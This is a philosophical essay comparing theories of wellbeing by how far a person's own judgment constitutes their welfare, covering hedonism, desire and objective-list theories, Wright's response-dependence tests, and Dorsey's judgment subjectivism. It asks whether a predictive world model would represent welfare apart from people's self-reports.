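# Theories of wellbeing, ranked by how far human judgment constitutes welfare

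## What do theories of wellbeing claim, and what would it be for a model to have a concept of welfare?

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers use the word more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where it mostly has to do with health. They count everything that makes a life good or bad for the person living it, so someone in the most terrible agony has a negative level of wellbeing. Utilitarians need an account of wellbeing because they hold that morality requires only maximizing it. Anyone deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from friends and family needs at least a rough one. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists in, including how far a person's own attitudes determine it.

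### Good in itself, and good for someone

A theory of wellbeing is about what is good for people in itself, not what is merely useful to them. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, gives the examples of house fires and clean water. House fires generally leave people worse off and clean water leaves them better off, but both do so through their effects. The philosophical question is which of those effects matter to a person for their own sake.

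Being good for a person also differs from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but it is still an open question whether it is good for the giver. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that this idea of "good for" makes no sense. In his view, someone who calls pleasure "good for me" can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that they have it, so "for me" adds nothing. *Well-Being* replies that Moore assumed what he needed to prove, namely that plain "good" is enough for every evaluative judgment we might want to make.

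In 1998, T. M. Scanlon held that success in one's rational aims and good personal relations both belong to wellbeing, but he thought it unlikely that any theory would ever explain what unites them or how to compare them, because so much depends on context. If he is right, a model of the world could represent a person's successes and friendships separately, without combining them into a single quantity and without leaving anything out. But people do make such comparisons, as when they weigh a salary against living near their friends or ask whether a project that promises years of discomfort would be worth it for them.

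### The main theories

The usual classification comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one, which they usually take to mean the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. A desire is fulfilled if the thing wanted comes about, even if the person never hears of it or feels any satisfaction. Parfit thought this implausible without some restriction. If he meets a sick stranger and wants him to recover, and the stranger does recover but Parfit never finds out, Parfit's own life does not seem to have gone any better. His narrower version, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life.

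Informed-desire theorists hold that a person's welfare depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, excluding any facts about what is good, rather than on what they actually want. Parfit treated this as a refinement within desire theory, though it is a large one, since the wants that matter may be ones nobody has. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates for good things include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent, and his candidates for bad things include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty.

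He ended the appendix by suggesting a composite view, that what is good for a person may be to have things like knowledge and love while strongly wanting them. Knowledge may then have no value for someone who doesn't care about it, and enjoying many other kinds of thing may have no value either. Philosophers now call such views hybrid theories.

Heathwood notes that these theories agree about most actual people. People tend to want, and would enjoy having, the things on a typical objective list, so a life that does well by one theory usually does well by the others. It is hard to tell the theories apart using actual people, so the literature is full of invented characters, such as the gifted mathematician who would rather count blades of grass. Anything that learned about welfare from records of ordinary lives would face the same difficulty, because those records would fit hedonism, a desire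 theory and an objective list almost equally well.

### Listing the goods and explaining them

Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, wants to abandon Parfit's three headings. Welfare nihilism, on which nothing is good for anyone, and L. W. Sumner's view that welfare is authentic happiness fit none of them comfortably. Woodard's more serious objection is that the headings conflate two questions Roger Crisp had separated. The enumerative question is which things make up a person's welfare, and the explanatory question is why those things do.

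Two people can agree that pleasure is good for us but disagree about why. It might be good because it is pleasant, because it satisfies the subject's desires, because it is objectively good, or, in Woodard's example, because Dionysus made it so. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, and that it is good because it fulfils human nature, is a hedonist about what is good for people but not about why it is good.

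Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why it is good. He compares them to the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and the divine command theory of ethics, which explains what makes an action wrong. Fletcher classes hedonism and objective list theories as lists, and his own has six items: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He classes the desire theory as an explanation, which yields a list only once we know what a particular person wants. A list doesn't have to come with an explanation, since a hedonist may hold that pleasure is good for people and that no further fact explains why.

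Two theories of wellbeing can agree on what is good or bad for people but disagree about why, and the explanation determines how much authority a person's attitudes have. Most people strongly want others not to deceive them. On the Success Theory, deception is bad for them because they do not want it. Parfit observes that an objective list theorist reverses this explanation and says that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. Both theorists list deception as bad, but only the Success Theorist is a subjectivist, someone who holds that every basic welfare good is, or is the object of, a favorable attitude of the subject. The two disagree about whether deception is bad for a person who does not mind it, so a learner that had acquired a perfectly accurate list for ordinary people would still have no basis for predicting whether deception is bad for that person.

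### World models and natural abstractions

A world model is the part of a learning system that represents how things are and predicts what the system will observe. Many of the quantities it represents are latent variables, which it infers and uses in prediction but never observes directly. For example, someone who rolls a die a thousand times sees the rolls and infers the die's bias. Other people's welfare also seems to be latent, since we infer how someone's life is going from signs such as their facial expressions and complaints. As the term is used here, a model has a concept of welfare if it contains a latent variable, or some combination of them, that rises and falls with welfare even when the usual signs are misleading.

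Good prediction does not guarantee that a model has a concept of welfare. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from W. V. O. Quine's famous point that two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. In practice, though, minds seem to converge on the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already picked out most of the things that words might refer to. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes as an explanation that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. On this hypothesis, those summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of learners would arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions.

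The 2025 paper turns part of this into a theorem. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a container. Alice explains them with a latent $\Lambda$. Her latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions. One is mediation, which means that once $\Lambda$ is known the chunks carry no further information about each other:

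$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either chunk alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

In realistic cases redundancy holds only approximately, so the requirement is that either chunk alone leaves very little uncertainty about $\Lambda$. Temperature passes both tests, because each chunk yields nearly the same estimate of it and, once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about the details of the other.

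Wentworth and Lorell prove that if $\Lambda$ is natural, Alice can be sure that it is a function of Bob's latent, as long as Bob's latent also mediates between the observables. This is because any information the two chunks share has to pass through Bob's latent, and $\Lambda$ can be read off either chunk, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, they prove that Alice has no guarantee if her latent is not redundant, because Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent, and her variable may not be recoverable from that.

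Natural latents do not always exist, and it is not obvious that welfare is one. Suppose one observable is a person's history of work, health and friendships, and the other is everything the person says and shows about how they feel. The redundancy condition is demanding because it would require each observable to be nearly enough by itself to determine how well the life is going. The theories' agreement in ordinary cases gives some reason to think welfare could qualify, since a learner that found the usual goods, satisfied wants and enjoyments occurring together could use one variable to summarize them. But a summary that works because they occur together may have no settled value when they don't, and those are the cases in which the theories disagree.

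The research so far offers little guidance. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone learning this mathematics, criticizes the standard examples for being gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely anything like friendship or goodness. A commenter lists "flourishing" among the words whose definitions include a judgment of good or bad. If so, a learner would have to represent what speakers approve of to use the word as they do, which it would not have to do for temperature.

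### The pointers problem

Even if a model has the right variable, it is unclear what would make that variable the right one. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth illustrates this puzzle with an AI that tries to find out what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, and the person ranks that world level with an otherwise similar one. When the pictures do include mass graves, probably from a news broadcast, the person ranks the world low. The AI may then conclude that the person prefers genocides that go unreported.

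The AI has learned the person's estimate of how good each world is, but people care about the actual state of the world. They want others to be happy, and a smile that hides misery does not satisfy that want. Wentworth models a person as an agent who chooses actions to maximize expected utility, $E[u(X)]$, where most of the variables $X$ are latent and $u$ takes their true values as inputs. The agent has only the expectation to act on, so even perfect knowledge of someone's behavior would not determine what they value. For example, a person can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never do or learn anything that bears on it.

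People can therefore be wrong about whether they have got what they value. A harder problem is that the variables they value belong to their own world model and may have no counterpart outside it. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, even though there are no ghosts. Trees are easier to match to something in the world, because the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. An alien with a very different mind could notice that examining one tree tells it something about the next. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

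People care about welfare itself, not just the appearance of it. Parents want their child's life to go well, and would not settle for a child who only seems to be doing well. Philosophers still dispute whether "going well" refers to anything real, and welfare nihilists in effect hold that it does not. Whether a friend is alive is clearly a separate matter from whether one believes it, but some theories deny that how well one's own life is going is separate from one's estimate of it, because they hold that the estimate makes the answer true.

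### From events to reports

It helps to set out the steps by which the facts of a life turn into an answer on a form:

events → experiences and desires → welfare judgment → report

A welfare judgment is a person's belief about how well their own life is going or what is good for them. A report is what the person says or marks down about it. Suppose a baker's business partner is secretly emptying the firm's account. The baker doesn't know about this event, enjoys the work, and wants an honest partner. The baker judges that life is going well and reports this by marking eight out of ten on a survey.

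A baker who enjoys life rates it an eight on a form, unaware of being deceived and robbed. Theories of wellbeing assess this case differently, but none identifies welfare with the rating itself. If welfare is whatever the person judges it to be, the baker is doing well. A hedonist agrees because the baker is enjoying life, at least until the theft comes to light. A desire theorist holds that welfare depends on whether the baker's desires are met, so in one respect the baker's life is already going badly. An objective list theorist can count the deception against the baker's welfare regardless of what the baker wants, while a hybrid theorist considers both what is happening and the baker's attitude toward it. An informed-desire theorist considers what the baker would want after learning the facts, rather than what the baker wants now.

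The eight, however, is what researchers can collect. Psychologists who study happiness usually understand it as contentment or satisfaction with life and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, measure it with self-reports and daily questionnaires. If the chain is roughly right, events affect these reports only through the judgment, apart from things like politeness or a misread scale. Information about the theft therefore wouldn't help a model trained on such reports predict today's answer. It would greatly improve a prediction of next year's accounts, and of what the baker will say after seeing them, so representing the theft would be useful in a good general world model, as would representing the baker's wants and moods. It is much less clear whether the model would combine them into a further quantity that falls today while the predicted report stays at eight. Wentworth's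 essay *Alignment By Default* takes up this kind of possibility.

Which part of this chain, or which relation between its parts, is welfare? And would a model that had learned to predict the world represent welfare separately from what people say about it? The answer to the second question depends heavily on the answer to the first. If welfare is the person's own judgment, a model that can tell sincere answers from insincere ones already has most of what is required to represent welfare. But the model could predict every answer on every form and still have no variable for welfare if welfare lies in the events.

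## What does it mean for judgment to constitute welfare rather than track it?

Suppose that people who think calmly and honestly about their own lives always judge correctly how well those lives are going. They might just be good judges, as an experienced farmer is a good judge of a cow's weight. Or their judging that a life goes well might be what makes it go well, so that there is no separate fact for them to get wrong.

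The puzzle goes back to Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates thinks that the gods love these actions because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks that the gods' love makes them pious. A longer list of pious actions wouldn't help, since both men would accept the same list. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this disagreement the Euthyphro contrast, and uses it to explain how qualities like color differ from qualities like shape. He starts from what he calls the Basic Equation:

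$$x \text{ is } F \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F, \text{ under certain conditions}$$

Here $S$ is a person and $F$ is a quality such as being red. Judgment constitutes the quality if the equation holds because $S$'s judgments determine which things are $F$, and merely tracks it if the equation holds because $S$ is good at detecting which things are $F$ independently of those judgments.

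Both explanations predict the same judgments as long as nothing interferes with the judging. When something does, they imply different things about the person's welfare. Suppose a drug makes a man judge that his life is going splendidly, leaves him clear-headed, and changes nothing else. If judgment constitutes welfare, his life is now going better, but if judgment tracks welfare, the drug has only made his judgment inaccurate. A model trained to predict people's answers would have to predict the same new answer in either case.

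### Color, shape and pain

Wright has to repair the equation before he can use it. Imagine a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its color well, $S$ needs light, but turning on the light makes the chameleon go green. So the chameleon is red, and yet $S$ would not judge it to be red under good conditions. Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front, which gives what he calls a Provisional Equation:

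$$\text{conditions } C \text{ hold} \;\rightarrow\; (x \text{ is } F \leftrightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F)$$

Assessing a life can change how well it is going. A contented woman who sits down to assess her life thoroughly may find that doing so spoils her contentment. If welfare is equated with judgment only when the conditions for judging are met, the equation applies to her only while she is making the assessment. It leaves open how her life was going in the weeks when she never thought about the question.

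A provisional equation states only that facts and judgments match. Wright treats a concept as judgment-dependent only if its equation also meets four conditions. The A Priority Condition is that anyone who has the concept could know by reflection alone that the equation is true. The Substantiality Condition is that $C$ can't be described as "whatever it takes to get the answer right", which would make any such equation trivially true. The Independence Condition is that $C$ can't be described in a way that assumes facts about which things are $F$, because something other than $S$'s judgment would then have already settled those facts. The Extremal Condition is that there must be no better explanation of why the equation meets the other three conditions than that judgment determines the facts.

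Color passes this test because the conditions for judging it can be stated without assuming that any particular thing is red. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must be attentive, have normal eyesight and understand the word "red". Wright chooses statistically normal conditions over ideal ones because "ideal for judging color" would just mean "whatever it takes to judge color correctly".

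Shape fails. A square surface can look like a trapezoid from an angle, so $S$ has to view it from several positions. $C$ must then require that the object keep its shape while $S$ moves, which assumes it already has one. Wright suggests avoiding this by having several people look at once from different sides. But shape also fails the A Priority Condition. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, which we can measure, and only experience could teach us that careful looking and careful measuring generally agree.

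The Extremal Condition is needed because of pain. Someone who has the concept of pain is in pain exactly when they judge that they are, and we can know this by reflection alone. But they judge correctly because they feel the pain, not because judging creates it.

### Testing "my life is going well for me"

The corresponding equation for welfare is that, if $C$ holds, $S$'s life is going well for $S$ if and only if $S$ judges that it is. What this equation implies about welfare depends on what we put into $C$.

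We might begin by requiring only that $S$ understands the question, pays attention to it and is thinking clearly. These conditions assume nothing about what makes a life go well, so they meet the Independence Condition. But the baker whose partner is secretly emptying the firm's account satisfies all three. The equation then implies that the baker's life is going well, and that learning about the theft could not show the earlier judgment to be mistaken. Some people accept this, but many others who understand the words reject it, which makes it doubtful that anyone could know the equation to be true just by reflecting on the concept.

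The natural response is to require more of $S$, perhaps knowledge of all the facts relevant to how well $S$'s life is going. But theories of wellbeing disagree about which facts those are, as they do about the theft. Requiring $S$ to know every fact would avoid taking sides, but no one has ever met that standard.

Moods raise the same difficulty. If a severely depressed man judges that his life is worthless, most of us would want to discount his judgment. But if we exclude depression because it makes people underrate their lives, we are assuming that their lives are going better than they think. We could instead exclude it because it is statistically unusual, as color-blindness is. That meets the Independence Condition, but it would also exclude great cheerfulness, and it would not exclude low expectations in a society that teaches half its members to expect very little.

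Wright ran into this obstacle with moral judgments. His example is the judgment that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge would examine Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could have foreseen, and would make no mistakes of fact or logic. The judge must also be "morally suitable", with the right principles or sentiments. We cannot say who is morally suitable without assuming some moral facts, so the Independence Condition fails. The Substantiality Condition fails too, because a judge with all the right principles could hardly get the answer wrong. Wright concluded that moral qualities are not judgment-dependent in the way colors are. If we require $S$ to have sensible views about what is worth having in life, the equation for welfare fails for the same reasons.

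Wright's account of intention may offer a way out. People can deceive themselves about their intentions in so many ways that "$S$ is not self-deceived" comes close to meaning "$S$ is right". So Wright takes this requirement out of $C$ and makes it a default assumption. We accept what people believe about their own intentions unless their conduct gives us evidence against it. It is fairly clear what that evidence would be, such as a man buying a carton of cigarettes after saying he intends to give up smoking. If we treated welfare the same way, it would be less clear what counts as evidence. If a woman says that her life is going well but weeps every evening, the weeping may show that she doesn't believe what she says, in which case her report doesn't express her judgment. To conclude that she does believe it and is mistaken, we would have to assume that misery is bad for her whatever she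 thinks about it, which is an assumption about welfare.

Even an equation that met the first three conditions might fail the Extremal Condition. A hedonist could say that people judge their lives correctly because they feel how enjoyable those lives are, just as they judge their pains correctly because they feel them. Someone who wants judgment to constitute welfare does best to keep the short list and accept what it implies about the baker. Those who reject that view can still hold that welfare depends on people's attitudes, because judgments are only one kind of attitude.

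### Four kinds of dependence

People who call welfare "subjective" may be making any of four separate claims: that it depends on a person's mind, on their pro-attitudes, on their welfare judgments, or on their reports.

Something can depend on the mind without depending on any pro-attitude. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, gives the example of knowledge, which is at least partly a mental state, but which a person can have without wanting it or caring about it. Anyone who counts knowledge as good in itself is therefore an objectivist. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, makes a similar point about hedonists who take pleasure to be a felt quality of experience. For them welfare depends on the mind but not on attitudes, though philosophers dispute whether pleasure is such a quality.

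A theory can also make welfare depend entirely on pro-attitudes while giving welfare judgments no authority, as the desire theory does. Alwood gives the example of John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When an event satisfies one of his ordinary desires, he agrees that he had the desire and that the event satisfied it, but insists that it did not benefit him even marginally. A desire theorist has to say that John benefited and is wrong to deny it. In a more extreme version, John always gets his welfare backwards, taking each benefit for a harm.

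Alwood argues that John can have the concept of wellbeing despite being so wrong about it, because being convinced of a mistaken ideology does not deprive someone of a concept. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is without accusing each other of not knowing what the word means. If the desire theory is true, a model could predict every one of John's answers without representing anything about how his life is going. To represent that, it would need to represent what he wants and whether he gets it.

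The usual classification of theories has no obvious place for welfare judgments. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) points out that hedonism is built on feelings and the desire theory on wants, but that none of the three standard theories seems to be built on the kind of mental state that involves reasoning. Some philosophers do hold such a theory, which Kelley calls judgment subjectivism in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* (2021). On this view, something is good in itself for a person if, and because, the person would believe under the proper conditions that it is.

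Even judgment subjectivism does not make welfare depend on reports. Alwood notes that if a person had the authority to make something good for themselves by deeming it good, they might still forget having done so and later sincerely deny that it benefits them.

### Whose judgment counts

Wright's account of intention is first-personal, because the judge is the person who has the intention. His account of Jones's remark is third-personal, because any suitable person may judge it and Jones's own opinion has no special authority. Judgment-dependence about welfare could take either form. Suppose a life goes well just when suitable observers would judge that it does. Welfare would then be response-dependent, but the person living the life might notice little difference from objectivism. If the observers agreed that a hermit needs friends, the hermit's own view would not matter. A model trained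 on what people say about other people's lives might learn to predict the observers' judgments very well but still fail to predict the hermit's.

The two forms also differ when the judges change. Wright holds that colors depend on the judgments of standard observers as they actually are, so tomatoes would still be red if everyone became color-blind tomorrow. Simon Blackburn thinks something similar is true of morality, though not of color. If everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, it would not become permissible, and people would have become worse. Welfare seems different, at least in matters of taste, because oysters stop being a treat for a man when he stops liking them. So a first-personal theory has to let a person's good change as the person changes, which is why it has trouble with the drug that makes a man judge that his life is splendid.

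Philosophers also disagree about whether it is concepts or properties that depend on our responses. Someone can have the concept of water without the concept of H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Similarly, a concept may depend on human responses even though the property it refers to does not. Philip Pettit holds that our concept of red refers to whatever property produces sensations of red in normal observers under normal circumstances. That property might be a physical feature of surfaces that would exist without any observers. Pettit and Frank Jackson later added that observers are not guaranteed to converge on a single property.

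People might use their judgments about lives to fix what they mean by "going well", while the property they pick out is something like enjoyment. A learner that started from those judgments could end up with a variable for enjoyment, which would sometimes contradict the judgments. If people's judgments did not converge, there would be no single property for the variable to represent.

### Where to draw the line between subjective and objective

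L. W. Sumner, who defended a subjective theory in 1995, treated two definitions of subjectivity as equivalent. The first is that a theory is subjective if nothing can benefit you unless you have a favorable attitude toward it. The second is that a theory is subjective if it makes your welfare depend at least partly on your attitudes. *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* (Sobel 1997) shows that they are not equivalent by describing a "reasonable objectivist", who thinks that the best flavor of ice cream for you depends partly on which you prefer, but that a seriously unequal relationship is bad for you whether you mind it or not. This view is objective under Sumner's first definition and subjective under his second.

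Sobel thinks the first definition better separates the people who actually disagree, but he finds a problem with it. A theory of welfare has to compare options, including unpleasant ones, so it needs to take account of preferences as well as favorable attitudes. Suppose that $X$ can be better for you than $Y$ only if you prefer $X$ to $Y$. If you would rather save ten thousand acres of rainforest than get an important promotion, for purely moral reasons, this definition implies that the promotion cannot be better for you, although it obviously might be. Sobel, himself a subjectivist, concludes that subjectivists need a way to separate the preferences that bear on a person's own welfare from the rest, and that nobody has yet found a convincing one.

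Heathwood addresses a different problem. If subjectivism is the view that things are good for us because of our pro-attitudes toward them, it has trouble accommodating the theory that welfare is happiness. Someone may be happy about many things without ever thinking about their own happiness, and so without having any attitude toward it. Heathwood therefore counts a theory as subjective if it implies that something is good in itself for a person if and only if either the person has a certain pro-attitude toward it or it involves such an attitude toward something. Being happy about one's job meets the second condition because it is a pro-attitude.

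The phrase "just in case" excludes hybrid theories, on which every good involves a pro-attitude but the attitude is not enough by itself. Heathwood therefore treats them as a third option. If we shortened his definition to "every basic good is, or is the object of, a pro-attitude", hybrid theories would count as subjective, even though they give a person's attitudes much less authority than the desire theory does.

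In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) distinguish subjective from objective theories by how much authority they give attitudes. On their "Revised Euthyphronic View", a theory is subjective because of the role it gives warrantless attitudes in making things good for us. Warrantless attitudes do not respond to any value in their objects. A preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla is an example, since chocolate has no greater worth. An abstract of a talk by Sobel, published by UMass Amherst, uses the name "enjoying the good" for views on which only warranted attitudes matter. On those views, a person's love of great art may add to their welfare, but only because the art deserves it, much as Socrates thought the gods loved the pious because it was pious. The role of warrantless attitudes seems the best test of how far people have the final say over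 their own good, because a theory can refer to attitudes throughout and still give warrantless ones no authority.

Even so, it does not settle whether welfare judgments are among the attitudes that count. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, restricts subjectivism to pro-attitudes that cannot be true or false, such as wanting and liking. A judgment that something is good for me can be true or false, so on that definition judgment subjectivism is not a form of subjectivism. Heathwood's list of pro-attitudes includes believing something valuable, so he can count judgment subjectivism as a form of subjectivism.

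Attitudes might also matter without being part of what is good for us. In *Structuring Wellbeing*, Frugé distinguishes the grounds of a person's welfare from whatever connects those grounds to welfare. He compares this to a town where the law forbids buildings of more than five stories. A taller building is illegal because of its height, but its height makes it illegal only because of the law. Similarly, friendship itself might make someone's life go better, but only because that person values friendship. Frugé calls his view objectivist about grounds and subjectivist about connections. A model of welfare with this structure would take facts about friendship and knowledge as inputs and weight each according to the person's values.

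### The resonance constraint

The main motive for subjectivism is Peter Railton's 1986 claim that what is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. He wrote that denying this would give "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers now call this the resonance constraint, or the alienation constraint. Heathwood admits that it more or less restates subjectivism, so subjectivists also appeal to particular cases, such as Henry, who dutifully learns a great deal about insects and gets nothing out of it.

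Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives another case. Ann finds her job tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative, and her religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that all three are still good for her in themselves. Dale Dorsey explains such cases with a strict version of the constraint, on which something is good for a person only if that person has the right kind of valuing attitude toward it.

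Fanciullo thinks this version is too strict. Infants, cats and dogs can be well or badly off, but they don't seem capable of valuing anything. He also imagines someone who spends their whole life enjoying food, dancing, books and games but never values enjoyment. If enjoyment were the only candidate good in this life, the strict version would imply that this life went no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo proposes requiring only "affective engagement", which means some positive feeling or attraction in connection with the supposed good. The person who enjoys food and dancing meets this requirement, but Ann doesn't meet it with her job, because she feels nothing of the kind about it. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists could all accept this requirement.

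Alwood goes further and argues that the constraint gives subjectivists no advantage over objectivists in general. He separates several claims that people make in its name. One is that a person's good must "fit" them, which he finds too metaphorical to decide anything. Another is that people cannot be alienated from their own good. But John is alienated from his, and desire theorists themselves have to accept his example, so everyone should reject that claim in its ordinary form. Perhaps John isn't completely alienated, since he at least wants the things that benefit him, but a hedonist can reply just as plausibly that nobody is completely alienated from their own pleasure.

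The claim Alwood finds most promising is that nothing benefits a person if it leaves them emotionally cold. Hedonists can easily accept this, and so can objective list theorists if they hold that friendship and virtue benefit people only when they include some good feeling. Simple desire theorists cannot, because an event may fulfil a person's desire without the person ever finding out. Interpreted this way, the constraint counts against one of the best-known subjectivist theories. The constraint is disputable, since many people think a real achievement can improve a life without changing how the life feels.

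The resonance constraint is only a necessary condition. It requires that a person's good and their responses go together, and an objectivist can accept this while explaining it in the opposite direction. Fletcher designed his list of six goods with this in mind. He argues that all six, including friendship and happiness, involve pro-attitudes, but denies that the pro-attitudes make them good.

According to one further version, nothing is good for a person unless they judge it good by their own authority. This would settle the matter in the person's favor, but Alwood sets it aside because it assumes what objectivists deny. Dorsey, however, thinks that people should be "sovereign" over their own good, and judgment subjectivism is his account of how they could be.

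## Is welfare whatever a person judges it to be?

The life satisfaction theory is the simplest way to make people sovereign over their own good. It says that a life goes exactly as well as the person living it judges. Few philosophers hold this theory, but something close to it is popular elsewhere. *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2023) explains that social scientists who study wellbeing most often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers, and the British Treasury uses life satisfaction as its main measure of wellbeing when it appraises policies. Some advocates call the measure democratic, because people can assess their lives by whatever they think important.

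Someone can use the survey question without accepting the theory. A hedonist, for example, might ask about satisfaction because it is easy to do and they think satisfied people are usually happy. The theory is the stronger claim that welfare consists in the judgment itself.

### Being satisfied with one's life

Being satisfied with life usually involves a pleasant feeling as well as a judgment. Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory has to rest on the judgment. If satisfaction were good because it feels good, every other good feeling would count too, and measuring only satisfaction would arbitrarily leave those feelings out.

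*Life satisfaction and its discontents* gives two cases in the theory's favor. In the first, a struggling artist is miserable from poverty and rejection, but judges emphatically that painting is a better life for her than accountancy. A hedonist has to tell her she is wrong if accountancy would make her happier. In the second, a man partied hard as a student and was very satisfied with his life then. In old age he turns puritanical and concludes that those years went badly for him. The theory is supposed to be appealing because it lets him revise his verdict.

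The second case seems to me less helpful to the theory than the first, because the man has made two incompatible judgments about the same years. The theory needs a rule for when a person must make the judgment, and both options are hard to accept. If the later judgment counts, how well he was doing at twenty depended on an opinion he formed at seventy, and no survey of students could have measured it. If the earlier one counts, his opinion at seventy has no authority over how well his own life was going at twenty.

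Sumner, the best-known defender of a theory of this kind, counts satisfaction toward welfare only if it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if it would survive learning the relevant facts. Suppose the deceived baker rates life at eight but would rate it at three after learning of the theft. On Sumner's view, the baker is not doing well. A second baker whose rating would not change is doing as well as before the theft, so the theft matters only because of what the person would think of it.

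Satisfaction is autonomous if the person formed it in the normal way, without manipulation. By this test, the satisfaction of a man whose drug makes him judge that his life is splendid is not autonomous. The test is harder to apply to people brought up to expect very little, because it depends on which kinds of upbringing count as manipulation.

The philosopher Dan Haybron raises two objections to life satisfaction theory that Plant thinks are weak. The first is that most people have no settled way of adding up the good and bad things in their lives, so any overall verdict is largely arbitrary. Plant replies that the theory is meant to let people add things up however they like. The second is that being satisfied means judging a life good enough, and someone might be satisfied with a life they think is going badly. Plant replies that, on this theory, such a person would be contradicting themselves.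 This reply works only if "satisfied" means "judges that life is going well". If some people use the word to mean that they have no complaints, this doesn't refute the theory, but the survey question measures something else.

Plant also argues that the life satisfaction theory is really a desire theory. Parfit described a version of the desire theory that counts only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. Plant asks how anyone could judge their life overall except by comparing it with how they want it to go. But the baker, who wants a life without betrayal and wrongly believes they have one, judges their life favorably even though this desire is unmet. Plant answers that some desire theories count only whether people believe they are getting what they want. Those versions come very close to the life satisfaction theory, but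 versions that require the desire to actually be met do not.

### Dorsey's judgment subjectivism

In Dorsey's theory, by contrast, people's judgments about particular things, such as friendship or being a philosopher, determine which things are good for them.

He reaches this view in two steps, which Kelley sets out. A recovering addict may want a drug badly without valuing it, and it would be strange to insist that the drug is good for him because he wants it. So Dorsey ties a person's good to what they value and not to everything they want. He then has to say what valuing is. Most subjectivists had taken it to be a kind of desire. In "Subjectivism without Desire", published in The Philosophical Review (2012), Dorsey argues that people value something to the extent that they believe it is good for them. With his conditions added, the theory is:

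$$x \text{ is good for } S \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ would believe that } x \text{ is good for } S, \text{ if coherent and after full consideration}$$

The belief is also supposed to explain why $x$ is good for $S$.

The coherence condition deals with conflicting judgments. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, repeats Dorsey's example of a gourmand who thinks it good for her in itself to eat food from Julia Child's recipes and bad for her in itself to eat French food. Child's recipes are French, so she values and disvalues the same thing under two descriptions. To find out what she values, we drop as few of her judgments as possible, starting with the weaker or more peripheral ones.

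Full consideration excludes judgments that rest on misunderstandings. Someone may think it would be good to be president of the United States only because he has no idea what the job is like. On Dorsey's view, he does not value being president, even while he thinks it would be good. The test covers the various ways a presidency might go, not just how it would actually go. If he would value it in most circumstances but not if he had children, then he values being president while childless.

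Other subjectivists idealize by replacing people's values with the values they would have if they knew more, whereas Dorsey uses his conditions to find out what people already value. Dorsey argues in the abstract of a talk at the University of Michigan that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked the difference between roles like these. The difference matters to him because he wants a person's good to be determined by that person's own values rather than those of a better-informed stranger.

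The baker's case shows how much this theory differs from the life satisfaction theory. The baker thinks the partnership is good, but would not think so after considering what a partnership with a thief would be like. The baker values an honest partnership and doesn't have one. The baker's judgment determines what would be good for the baker, but whether the baker has it depends on what happens.

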